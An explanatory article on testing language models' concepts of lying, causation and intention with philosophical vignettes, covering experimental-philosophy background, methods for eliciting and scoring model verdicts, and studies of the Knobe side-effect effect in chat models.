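# Testing language models' concepts of knowledge, causation, intention and harm with thought-experiment cases

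## What can a verdict about an invented case show about a concept?

Philosophers have long tested definitions of knowledge, causation, intention and similar notions against short invented stories. In the early 2000s, some of them began presenting these stories to ordinary people in controlled studies, an approach called experimental philosophy. Researchers now give the same stories to language models, the computer systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Such a story, usually a few sentences long and followed by a question, is called a vignette, and the answer a person or model gives, such as "yes, he did it intentionally", is called a verdict. Verdicts are easy to collect and count, but it is much less clear what they show about the concept behind the word. Most of the thinking on that question comes from work on people.

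### The method of cases

The method of cases starts from a proposed definition. On the classical theory of concepts, a definition states conditions that are each necessary for the concept to apply and together sufficient. In the stock example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), someone is a bachelor if and only if he is an unmarried man. To test a definition, a philosopher invents a case and asks whether it meets the conditions and whether the word applies. A condition is not necessary if the word applies to a case that lacks it, and the conditions are not sufficient if the word does not apply to a case that meets them all. Socrates looked for counterexamples to definitions of courage and knowledge in this way, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*.

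Lying is a better example than bachelorhood because everyone uses the word and its definition is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) begins with a dictionary definition, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive". A case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* challenges this definition. Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards Gris is in the cemetery. By chance, Gris is there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta's statement was true, so by the dictionary definition he did not lie. Anyone who judges that he did lie has a counterexample to the requirement that a lie be false. What the encyclopedia calls the traditional definition drops that requirement. Under this definition, to lie is to make a statement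 to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it to be true.

The dictionary definition is also too broad. In a case from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. On both definitions she misleads John without lying. Now suppose that Valentino does not have mononucleosis but Mary believes he does. Her statement is false and she means to deceive John, which is enough for a lie on the dictionary definition, yet it is hard to see how a mistake about a diagnosis could turn her evasion into a lie.

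A verdict about a case can help decide between rival definitions only if they disagree about that case. The two definitions above agree about ordinary lies, so even a thousand of those would not separate them. The vignettes in this literature are often contrived for this reason. In the best-known example, the Gettier case, someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Most philosophers have concluded from such cases that knowledge is more than justified true belief.

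### From one philosopher's judgment to many participants

The argument about Ibbieta depends on a verdict about the case, which traditionally came from the philosopher who invented it. In *Experimental Philosophy*, Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) discuss Frank Jackson's defence of this practice. Jackson accepted that how ordinary people would judge a case is an empirical question, but thought philosophers could usually answer it by consulting their own intuitions or asking their students about the case.

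A philosopher's impression of what most people would say about a case can be wrong, as work on pain suggests. Christopher Hill reported that when he asked informants whether an injured soldier might have a severe pain while sincerely denying it, all of them were inclined to dismiss the idea as absurd. Reuter and Sytsma later gave 57 participants a vignette about soldiers who deny feeling any pain until the battle is over. Asked to choose between two descriptions, 70.2% preferred the one in which the soldier has a pain during the battle but does not feel it. The sample is small and the choice was forced, but the result casts doubt on Hill's impression of common opinion.

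Experimental philosophers also borrowed their study designs from psychology. They vary one feature of a story, called a factor, and hold the rest fixed, so that two vignettes form a matched pair. They assign participants to the versions at random to guard against one group being different from the start, and they use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone might produce.

Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow*, applied this design to the falsity condition. In one of their stories, Samantha's boss asks where her colleague Allen is. Samantha thinks he is taking an extra coffee break, but she says he is meeting a client. Allen is out for coffee in one version and happens to be meeting a client in the other. Across four such stories, 47 participants answering under time pressure judged that the speaker had lied in 90% of trials when the statement was false and in 59% when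 it was true. The stories had labelled each statement "true" or "false", which might have led participants to rely on the label. So in a second experiment Turri and Turri removed the labels, assigned 125 new participants to one version each, and made them wait at least thirty seconds before answering. The results were similar, at 94% and 58%.

Neither definition fits these numbers well. Most participants called the true statement a lie, which counts against the dictionary definition. But truth made a difference of more than thirty percentage points, and on the traditional definition it should have made none. A philosopher working alone would probably have reported only a yes or no and missed this difference.

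### Applying a concept, defining it, and the process in between

A person who knows the word "lie" applies it to some cases and not to others. If asked, she can usually also state a rule for when the word applies. The process that produces her verdicts is a third thing, which nobody observes directly. If people thought as the classical theory describes, her verdicts, her stated rule and the underlying process would agree. She would have a definition, check each of its conditions against the case, and presumably be able to report what she had checked.

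There are good reasons to doubt that concepts have the structure of definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts notes that philosophers have produced very few successful definitions and none that is uncontroversial. After decades of papers on knowledge, they still agree much more readily that the old definition fails than on what should replace it. Psychologists have also found that people rate apples as more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit. A checklist of conditions does not explain either result. Prototype theory explains them better, because it holds that a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the features the concept encodes, and no single feature need be necessary.

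In 1981, Coleman and Kay proposed a prototype of this kind for "lie", with three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it to be false, and the speaker intends to deceive. According to a passage quoted by the language-history blog hellog (2016), they asked participants to judge stories covering all eight combinations of these elements, which let them compare how much each element counted. Falsity mattered least. Adha (2020) says that most people would nevertheless define a lie simply as a false statement, although English, Spanish, Arabic and Hungarian speakers give most weight to what the person making the statement believed when they judge cases. If that is right, there is a gap, meaning a systematic mismatch between someone's verdicts and what her own stated rule implies for the same cases. However, the claim about definitions is only an assertion, and to establish a gap,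 a researcher has to collect the rule and the verdicts from the same people.

Gilbert Ryle's address *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) is the classic discussion of why people can apply a concept without being able to define it. Ryle used "knowing that" to mean considering propositions, such as recipes or instructions, to guide action, and "knowing how" to mean the ability to act intelligently without considering them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* summarizes his position as the claim that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that.

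The argument for that priority is a regress, and Hertzberg (2023) gives an everyday version in *Acting Automatically*. Someone assembling furniture from printed instructions must know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver, and applying instructions is itself a skill. If every skill needed instructions, she would need further instructions for applying the first set, then more for applying those, without end. So people must be able to exercise some skills without following instructions.

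Sorting cases looks like a skill. Tacit concept use is sorting cases in a regular way without needing, or even being able, to state the rule that would produce the sorting. Wittgenstein held a view close to this. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), he suggested that having a concept may consist in appreciating its role in thought and practice, without knowing a definition.

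The regress argument shows that people cannot consult a rule before every intelligent act, but a mechanism in the brain might still apply a rule that the person never notices. Critics of Ryle's tradition, including Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky, argued that the best explanation of an ability will appeal to inner representations of such rules. A person's failure to define "lie" is therefore weak evidence that the brain applies no rule. But even verdicts that fit a rule perfectly do not show that the rule produced them.

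### Do verdicts reveal the concept?

The main dispute about the method concerns what influences a verdict besides the concept. Turri and Turri suspected that some participants answer yes to a plain yes-or-no question only to acknowledge that the speaker thought he was lying, or to blame him for trying. In an earlier study of theirs, nearly 80% called a dishonest but true statement a lie when the only options were yes and no. When both options granted that the speaker had tried to lie, and participants had only to say whether he had succeeded, the figure was 10%, compared with 90% for a false statement. Alex Wiegmann, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann replied that the new options, not the yes-or-no question, distorted the answers. They argued that people do not naturally separate trying to lie from lying, and that participants given this odd contrast may have tried to make sense of it by using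 the truth of the statement.

Turri and Turri list four readings of the accumulated results:

- "Lie" is a prototype concept, and falsity is central to the typical lie without being required.
- Falsity is required, and blame or taking the speaker's perspective hides this.
- Falsity is not part of the concept, and the experimental tasks make it look as if it were.
- People have more than one concept of lying.

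They tentatively favour the first. For anyone who collects verdicts, the size of the wording effect matters more. Changing the answer options moved the figure for true statements by about 70 points, while changing the truth of the statement under a plain question moved it by 31 to 36. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but a percentage of this sort plainly depends on the wording of the question as well as on the concept. Researchers disagree in the same way about the side-effect effect, which is people's tendency to call a foreseen harmful side effect intentional more often than a matched helpful one. Some count it as part of the concept of intention, and others as a distortion caused by blame.

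Verdicts also shift with framing and differ between groups. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe told 41 participants about a universe in which earlier events fix everything that happens. 86% said no when asked in the abstract whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, but only 28% said no when asked about a particular man there who burns down his house to kill his family. Adha's doctoral dissertation on lying found that Hungarians and Russians gave most weight to what the speaker believed, while Indonesians and Chinese gave most weight to whether the statement was false.

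Some experimental philosophers conclude from results like these that nobody should base a theory on a verdict before testing how stable the verdict is. Sytsma and colleagues discuss this argument as the restrictionist challenge. The evidence is poor for the common reply that trained philosophers judge cases better than lay people do. Several studies have found that the same irrelevant factors sway philosophers, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that their judgments resemble lay judgments more than one might have expected. Researchers still disagree about how widespread the variation between groups is.

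Variation in verdicts between groups is a bigger problem for some conclusions than for others. A philosopher who uses verdicts about "knowledge" to draw conclusions about knowledge itself needs a reason to trust one group's verdicts over another's. A researcher describing how a given population uses a word can report the variation as part of the description. She still has to deal with the wording problem, because an answer given to express blame is misleading evidence of how any population uses "lie".

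### Putting the cases to a language model

A language model is a very large set of numerical settings that developers have adjusted, by training on a vast body of text, until the model predicts well what comes next. Given a vignette and a question, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, including "yes" and "no", and software uses these probabilities to pick the words of the answer one at a time. A base model has had only this training. It continues the text it is given, so it may extend the story or add a second question instead of answering. A fine-tuned model, such as a chat assistant, has been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Both kinds of model give verdicts that depend on how people write about such cases, but a fine-tuned model's verdicts also depend on what its developers and raters rewarded, which may differ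 from ordinary usage on questions of harm or blame.

Researchers can study these verdicts without first deciding whether the model has a mind. They change one factor in a matched pair of vignettes, see whether the probability of "yes" changes, and compare the result with human participants' verdicts on the same vignettes. This human baseline includes the participants' disagreement. In Turri and Turri's second experiment, 42% said that Samantha did not lie when Allen really was meeting a client. A model that always answers that she lied matches the majority but does not reproduce that split.

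Saying that a model has a concept of lying can be shorthand for a regularity in how it sorts cases. Philosophers have long described machines in this way. Daniel Dennett's example was a chess computer that we can sensibly say thinks it should bring its queen out early, although nothing in its program represents that thought.

Some philosophers would object that sorting cases is not enough to count as having a concept. Robert Brandom compared creatures that only discriminate reliably to thermometers, which respond to temperature but infer nothing from it. Even philosophers who identify concepts with abilities usually include the ability to draw inferences, and they reserve concepts for cognitive agents. The objection matters for testing however one uses the word "concept". A model might call Ibbieta's statement a lie and then, two questions later, deny that he believed it was false. Counting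 its answers to the first question would not reveal this inconsistency.

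## How are a model's verdicts collected and turned into measurements?

Comparing a model's verdicts on matched pairs with people's takes a set of stories, repeated questioning, and some way of turning answers into numbers.

### Building and running a study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is more inclined to call an act a cause when the act is unusual. The researcher invents a story in which Ana and Ben share a flat. One afternoon they each switch on a heater, and the fuse blows. The researcher asks the model, "Did Ben cause the fuse to blow?" To vary how unusual Ben's act is, the story says either that he runs his heater every afternoon or that he has never done so before. The causal structure also varies, so that either the fuse blows only when both heaters are running or one heater is enough to blow it. Combining these two factors gives four vignettes, and within each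 structure the usual and unusual versions form a matched pair.

Changing only one factor can be difficult. If the researcher made Ben's act unusual by adding a house rule against afternoon heating, the act would also become forbidden, and either change could change the verdict. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, call features that are bundled together "aliased". Their example is an experiment on attitudes to immigration that changed an immigrant's name, face and country of origin together, so its results could not show which of these affected attitudes.

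The researcher then puts each vignette to the model in a fresh conversation, because a model's answer depends on all the text in the conversation, including earlier stories and its own earlier answers. If it has just answered that Ben caused the blown fuse when his act was unusual, it may repeat that answer for the next version only because it gave it before. Earlier stories and answers also influence human participants, and the researcher can only limit this by giving each person one version or by checking whether later answers differ from first ones. With a model, a fresh conversation removes the problem, provided the service stores nothing between conversations.

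Researchers next repeat the question, because a model may answer it differently on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At zero, the software always picks the most probable next word, so a model that barely favours "yes" answers "yes" every time, just as a nearly certain one does. At higher settings, the share of "yes" answers over many runs estimates the underlying probability. A hundred runs give a more precise figure for one model on one story, but they are not equivalent to a hundred participants, and researchers need more stories to test whether the result holds beyond Ana and Ben.

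Finally, the researcher needs a human baseline for the same stories, with the same question and answer options. For *MoCa* (2023), a comparison of models with people on causal and moral stories, Nie, Zhang and colleagues collected 25 yes-or-no answers for each of 206 stories. They classed a story as ambiguous if 40% to 60% of people answered yes, which was the case for 75 stories. A baseline of this size is rough, because if 60% of the whole population would answer yes to a story, a sample of 25 could easily show anything from about 40% to 80%. Some stories were therefore probably classed as ambiguous by mistake, and others wrongly left out.

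### Four ways of reading a verdict

The most direct method uses the model's next-word probabilities. The researcher divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.3 and "no" has 0.1, the verdict is 0.75. This method detects small leanings without asking the question repeatedly, but it ignores the remaining 0.6, which might belong to openings such as "It depends". Many services also withhold most of the probabilities. OpenAI's, for example, returned only the 20 most probable words or word pieces when *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of this kind. The first word may also be a poor guide to the rest of the answer. The paper cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who found that the most probable first word often did not match the answer a model gave when it could write freely.

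A second method is the forced choice. The researcher instructs the model to reply only "yes" or "no", and the software can block any other output. The results are easy to count, but they don't show hesitation because each run yields just one of two words. Nie and colleagues had no access to probabilities for the chat models in their study. They first presented a few stories ten times each at a high temperature and got the same response every time. They then took one answer per story and recorded it as a probability of 1. They also let these models answer "not sure", which they scored as 0.5, the same score as an evenly split group of people would get.

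Forcing a choice can also change the verdict. According to Ahnert and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues found that adding format instructions, or telling a model to take a clear stance, changed which option it chose. The names of the options can matter too. Models favour some moves in rock-paper-scissors, so Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z.

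Rating scales keep some of the detail that a forced choice loses. The model might rate from 1 to 7 how strongly it agrees that Ben caused the fuse to blow. But a model's 5 may not correspond to a person's 5, and neither rating guarantees a "yes" in a forced choice. A scale is also less useful if the model uses little of its range, as Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports for two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o.

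A related approach is to ask the model for a probability for each option. Ahnert and colleagues found that these probabilities matched the spread of human answers well on all four of their political surveys. However, they told the models to act as a political scientist predicting how a described person would respond. A model might predict people's verdicts well but give different ones itself when asked directly whether, for example, Ben caused the fuse to blow.

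In the fourth method, the model answers freely and researchers classify the text afterwards. This preserves hedges, conditions and reasons, such as "Ben contributed, but so did Ana". It also adds a second source of error, because someone has to decide whether that reply counts as a yes. The classifier is now often another language model, or the same one. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, supports this directly.

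*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) gives reason for caution about that step. It discusses studies in which GPT-4 looked for moral themes in online comments. When asked a separate yes-or-no question about each theme, GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as concerning authority. When shown all the themes at once, it applied the authority label far too often, and only 13% to 19% of those labels were correct. Changing the wording of the instructions therefore reversed the direction of the error. I expect smaller errors in deciding whether a reply amounts to "yes", which is much easier than detecting a moral theme. Sorting replies by the reason they give for a verdict is closer in difficulty to detecting a theme.

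The choice of method measurably affects the results. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight variants using 32 million simulated answers from ten models. In one check, they reversed the order of the options or replaced their full text with letters, without changing the questions. They then measured how consistent the answers were, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. For the largest models, reading first-word probabilities scored 0.27, forced choice 0.74, and free text classified afterwards 0.76. They advise against using word probabilities for simulated surveys. Their questions were about politics and had several options, so the ranking may not carry over to yes-or-no questions about causes, but relying on one method alone is still risky in a vignette study.

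### Refusals and invalid answers

Some replies contain no verdict because the model declines to judge, answers a different question or ignores the required format. Sometimes this removes a whole model from a study. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) got no valid results from Gemini Pro or Llama 2, which left only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as incorrect when scoring individual predictions, and left out results with more than 10% invalid answers when comparing groups. Counting invalid answers as incorrect is hard to apply to vignettes, which may have no correct answer.

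Refusals distort a comparison most when they are more common in one version of a story than in the other. Suppose a researcher runs a harmful and a helpful version of a story 100 times each. The harmful version gets 40 yes answers, 10 no answers and 50 refusals, while the helpful version gets 30 yes and 70 no. If she drops the refusals, the "yes" rates are 0.8 and 0.3, a difference of 0.5. If she scores each refusal as half a yes, the difference is 0.35, and if she counts only explicit yes answers out of all runs, it is 0.1. None of these is obviously the right figure, so readers can judge the result only if she reports the number of refusals for each version.

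### The weight of a factor

Once every answer is a number, the researcher can calculate how much each factor matters. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller and colleagues proposed for experiments on political choice. In one of theirs, 311 people chose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates whose age, income, religion and five other attributes varied at random. For vignettes with yes-or-no questions, the AMCE is the mean verdict with the factor present minus the mean verdict with it absent:

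$$\text{weight of } F = \overline{Y}_{F\ \text{present}} - \overline{Y}_{F\ \text{absent}}$$

For people, $Y$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For a model, it is the probability of "yes" or the share of "yes" answers over repeated runs. The weight runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the factor makes no difference on average.

The words "on average" are important. Here are invented results for the four versions of the fuse story, giving the chance that a model answers "yes, Ben caused it":

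| | Ben's act unusual | Ben's act usual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heaters needed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Either heater enough | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The overall weight of unusualness, 0.2, is the average of an effect of 0.4 when both heaters were needed and zero when either was enough. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Another model that answered "yes" with probability 0.7 to every unusual version and 0.5 to every usual one would have the same weight of 0.2, even though its answers didn't depend on the causal structure. A weight of zero can be even more misleading, since it could come from effects of 0.3 and −0.3 that cancel out.

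The weight also depends on the mix of stories. If the structure in which both heaters were needed made up eight of every ten stories in each condition, the weight of unusualness would be 0.32 instead of 0.2, even though the model's answer to each story stayed the same. Hainmueller and colleagues make this dependence part of the definition and count it as both an advantage and a drawback. A researcher can choose a mix that reflects the situations she cares about, but it is not always clear which mix that should be. The difficulty is worse for concepts, because nobody knows how often people encounter each causal structure in ordinary life. Reporting the effect separately for each structure avoids the problem.

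### When factors do not vary independently

The calculation above assumes that the other factors are balanced between the two groups of stories. If they are not, the weight assigned to a factor can reflect the effect of something else.

Suppose, in another invented case, that a group of people ignores whether an event is unusual but cares whether someone acted or failed to act. They answer "yes, he caused it" 80% of the time for actions and 40% for omissions. The researcher has collected her stories from published experiments, and three quarters of the unusual events happen to be actions, compared with one quarter of the usual ones. The mean verdict is then 0.7 for unusual events and 0.5 for usual ones, so unusualness gets a weight of 0.2 even though it has no effect on the group's answers.

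This error can distort a comparison between people and a model even though both judged the same stories. A model that answered "yes" 60% of the time to both actions and omissions would get a weight of 0 for unusualness. The researcher would conclude that people and the model differ over unusual events, when they actually differ over omissions.

Nie and colleagues faced this problem because they took their stories from 24 earlier papers. They argue that factors should vary roughly at random across papers with different aims, but acknowledge that their selection may have biased their weights. They also report confidence intervals, which show how much a weight might vary by chance. These intervals do not correct the bias, and adding more stories with the same imbalance would only narrow them around the wrong values.

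The remedy is to vary the factors independently, either by writing every combination, as in the fuse story, or by assembling stories at random. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) used constrained randomisation to generate up to 50,000 dilemmas per model. In each, a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and the dilemmas vary in features such as the number, age and species of the potential victims. Templates make random assembly possible for car accidents, but it is harder for stories about intention or knowledge, where some combinations make no sense. Researchers can leave those combinations out, but then they cannot estimate any effect that depends on them.

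### What counts as agreeing with people?

Studies use at least three standards for how closely a model matches the human baseline, and a model can meet one while failing another.

The simplest standard is agreement with the majority, but it doesn't measure whether a factor affects a model's answers as much as it affects people's. Suppose two versions of a story differ in one factor, and 90% of people answer yes to the first version and 60% to the second. The factor's weight for people is the difference, 0.3. A model that always answers yes agrees with the majority on both versions, but its weight for the factor is 0. A model that answers yes with probability 0.45 to the first version and 0.15 to the second has the same weight as people, even though it usually disagrees with the majority on both.

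Correlation measures whether the model's verdicts rise and fall with people's across conditions, but not whether the two match in overall level or in the size of the changes. If the share of people answering "yes" is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in three conditions, a model that gives "yes" probabilities of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.76 correlates perfectly with them. Yet the model favours "yes" in the two conditions where most people answer "no", and its probability of "yes" rises by only 0.06 from the first condition to the third, while the share of people answering "yes" rises by 0.6.

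This happens with real data too. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that in 2023 Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's and found a correlation of 0.95. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. Over such a range, a model can achieve a high correlation by getting the broad order right, even if it misses the small differences that matched pairs test. The Ohio State study, led by Matthew Grizzard, likewise found high correlations between models' ratings and the average ratings of 940 people, but the two differed clearly in 52 of 60 situations.

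Equal factor weights are a more demanding standard, because the model has to respond to each feature in the right direction and by the right amount. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study, versions of GPT-4 from March 2023 to January 2024 had preferences in the same direction as people's on nearly every feature. But their weights for sparing humans over pets, and larger groups over smaller ones, were above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people. Part of that difference may arise because people disagree with one another, which lowers their average weight, while a single model can give the same answer almost every time. Equal weights don't guarantee a match either, since the two invented models in the fuse example weight unusualness equally but treat causal structure quite differently.

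Different measures can favour different models, even on the same stories. On the causal stories of Nie and colleagues, GPT-4 put 43% in the same category (yes, no or ambiguous) as people did, the highest score of any model they tested. Alpaca-7B, a much smaller model, scored 32%. But Alpaca's verdicts were closer to the human percentages, with a mean error of 0.28 against GPT-4's 0.44, even though it was no better than chance at separating the clear "yes" stories from the clear "no" stories. Cautious answers can produce this result, because a verdict of 0.5 is never more than 0.5 from the human figure, while a confident answer can be much further off.

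For the study of concepts, it is usually most useful to compare effects in matched pairs, reported separately for each level of the other factors. Experimental philosophers' claims about people, such as the side-effect effect, are about differences of this kind. Studies should also report the overall level of the verdicts, since a model could show the human difference while almost never answering yes. No model should have to match people more closely than people match each other. Ahnert and colleagues estimated that limit by repeatedly drawing a third of their human respondents and measuring how well the subsamples matched the human data. Researchers running a vignette study can do something similar by randomly splitting the participants in half and comparing the factor weights of the two halves.

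## Do models judge harmful side effects to be intentional, as people do?

### The chairman cases

Joshua Knobe discovered the side-effect effect, also called the Knobe effect, with a matched pair of vignettes published in 2003. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about harming or helping the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which has the predicted effect. Participants rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and said whether he had acted intentionally.

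Knobe gave each version to 39 people in a Manhattan park, and 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. The weight of harm, the difference between the two shares, is 0.59. For a second pair, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, the shares were 77% and 30% with 42 people. The result is surprising because the chairman's attitude seems the same in both versions. He foresees the effect on the environment, doesn't care about it, and acts for the money. If "intentionally" only described his state of mind, replacing "harm" with "help" should not have changed people's answers.

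Later work has mostly confirmed the effect. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put a German version of the chairman cases to 2,295 people drawn at random from the population. In the harm case, 90.5% called the side effect intentional, compared with 7.5% in the help case, a difference of 83 percentage points. This difference varied with gender, migration background and whether the person held a managerial job, but not with personality traits.

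At least one study failed to replicate the Knobe effect. *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect") tested 416 Iranian university students on eight harmful and eight helpful scenarios, with 26 students per scenario, and did not find the asymmetry in any of them. Even with groups this small, a difference as large as Knobe's would show up nearly every time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The scenarios and the population both differed from Knobe's, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

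### Part of the concept, or a distortion of it?

*Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non Autistic* reports no consensus on what causes the effect but describes Knobe's own account as the leading one. On that account, moral evaluation is part of how people apply the concept of intentional action. For example, people may compare an agent's attitude with the one they expect of him. They expect a chairman to be reluctant to harm the environment, so his indifference looks like a willingness to harm it. They expect him to be at least a little pleased about helping, so the same indifference looks like a lack of interest in helping.

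The main rival view is that the concept of intentional action is morally neutral and concerns only what the agent wanted, believed or planned. On this view, blame interferes with how people apply the concept. Someone annoyed with the chairman says that he harmed the environment intentionally even though, by her own concept, he did not. Mark Alicke and Thomas Nadelhoffer have argued that participants make this kind of mistake.

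Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that participants may have beliefs about the chairman's attitudes that the story doesn't state, and that these beliefs may differ between the two versions. This explanation requires neither a moral concept of intentional action nor an error by participants. A reader might assume, for example, that a chairman who goes ahead after a warning has accepted the harm in order to make his profit, whereas in the helpful version he has nothing comparable to accept.

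These explanations make different predictions:

- If moral evaluation is part of the concept, the asymmetry should survive when participants are calm and have time to think. It should probably also appear with related words, and it does appear with "decide" and "oppose".
- If blame distorts a neutral concept, the asymmetry should shrink when participants have less reason to blame the agent, and participants who see both versions side by side should be inclined to correct themselves.
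- If participants have further beliefs about the agent, the asymmetry should disappear once the stories spell out his attitudes fully enough to make those beliefs the same.

Blame could distort the use of "decide" as easily as the use of "intentionally", which weakens the evidence from related words. The German survey bears on one simple version of the blame explanation, in which people answer "yes, intentionally" only because they have no other way to condemn the chairman. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues asked about blame first, so participants had already condemned him before the question about intention, and nine in ten still said yes. But this order may also have put participants in a blaming frame of mind, which would strengthen a subtler distortion.

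I don't think finding the asymmetry in a language model would settle this dispute. People produce the asymmetry whether or not it is a mistake, and models learn from what people write and which answers they prefer. Both main explanations therefore predict that a model that imitates human verdicts well enough will call the harm intentional and the help unintentional. A model presumably isn't annoyed with the chairman, but it could copy a pattern that began as a bias without having anything like the emotion behind it. Its verdicts therefore wouldn't show that annoyance plays no part in people's. Model results can show whether the asymmetry is there, how large it is, and perhaps which stage of training produced it.

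### Four chat models from 2023

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight human studies with four chat models. The studies covered intention, deception, causation, moral values, consent, hindsight in legal judgment, and the interpretation of rules. The models, all now old, were OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023 version), Google's Gemini Pro, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b.

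The researchers collected 100 responses per model for each study, or 200 for the one on consent. They instructed the models to reply with a number and not to explain their reasoning, so the data contain verdicts but no stated rule to compare them with. They set fairly high temperatures to encourage varied answers. GPT-4 ran at 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the others at 0.85 or 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose these settings from a few trial runs, and the same temperature does not produce the same amount of variation in different models.

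For the chairman cases, each model first rated blame or praise and then said whether the chairman had acted intentionally, in the same order as the human participants. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 answered "intentional" in every harmful case and in no helpful case. Llama 2 also called the harm intentional more often than the help, but less consistently. On a measure of association that is 0 when the version makes no difference and 1 when it fully determines the answer, the first three models scored 1 and Llama 2 scored 0.39. Almeida and colleagues discarded 12 unusable responses from Claude 2.1 and one from Llama 2, all in the harmful version, but these were too few to account for the result.

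The three uniform models match the majority of people on both versions, but they exaggerate the effect. Their weight of 1 is 0.41 higher than in Knobe's original sample and 0.17 higher than in the German sample. They never give the minority's answer, even at temperatures chosen to produce variety.

The order of the questions could also matter here, because a high rating for blame or praise may have made "yes" more likely on the second question, about intention. In the helpful version, however, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro tended to give the chairman higher praise ratings than people did but never answered that he had helped intentionally, which suggests that a high rating alone doesn't lead to a "yes". Blame could still have an effect that praise lacks, and testing this would require asking about intention alone.

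OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 answered the moral question quite differently. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), it gave the chairman maximum blame for harming the environment in every run and maximum praise for helping it in 99.2% of runs. Knobe's participants were much more willing to blame than to praise. GPT-3.5 rated only blame and praise, so these results don't show whether it would have called either effect intentional.

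### What newer models do

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) recreated twelve classic experiments, including both of Knobe's, with smaller models from 2025 and 2026 as the participants. Each simulated experiment had as many participants as the original, so the chairman cases had 78.

Their main score measures whether the model's data and the human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. They convert each data set into a probability that the effect is real, $\pi_h$ for people and $\pi_a$ for the model, and calculate the chance that both support the same answer:

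$$A = \pi_h\pi_a + (1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a)$$

In a check on four models, the average score for agreement with the human results of Knobe's study was 0.968 out of 1, and it stayed above 0.9 when the stories were reworded. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.998 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b scored 0.997. The ten models averaged only about 0.40 across the whole benchmark, so the side-effect effect is one of the easier human results for models to reproduce.

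The score is a poor measure of the size of the effect. The human evidence in Knobe's study is so strong that $\pi_h$ is almost exactly 1, so $A$ is close to $\pi_a$. A model that answered "intentional" in every harmful case and no helpful one would score about 1, as would a model that matched the human figures of 82% and 23%. Under the formula that Liu and colleagues use for tables of yes and no answers, a model with 59% and 26%, just over half the human difference, would still score about 0.9. These results therefore show that newer models have the asymmetry, but not whether it has become more or less exaggerated since 2023.

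No published study has turned up that tests the leading models of late 2026 on the chairman cases. The nearest evidence is about how models judge a person's motives, rather than whether they judge a side effect to be intentional. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story in which a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports this within the clinic, to the authorities or to the press. Models and people rated his possible motives on a six-point scale. When he reported the fraud, four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) all rated the intent to harm or embarrass the colleague lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points.

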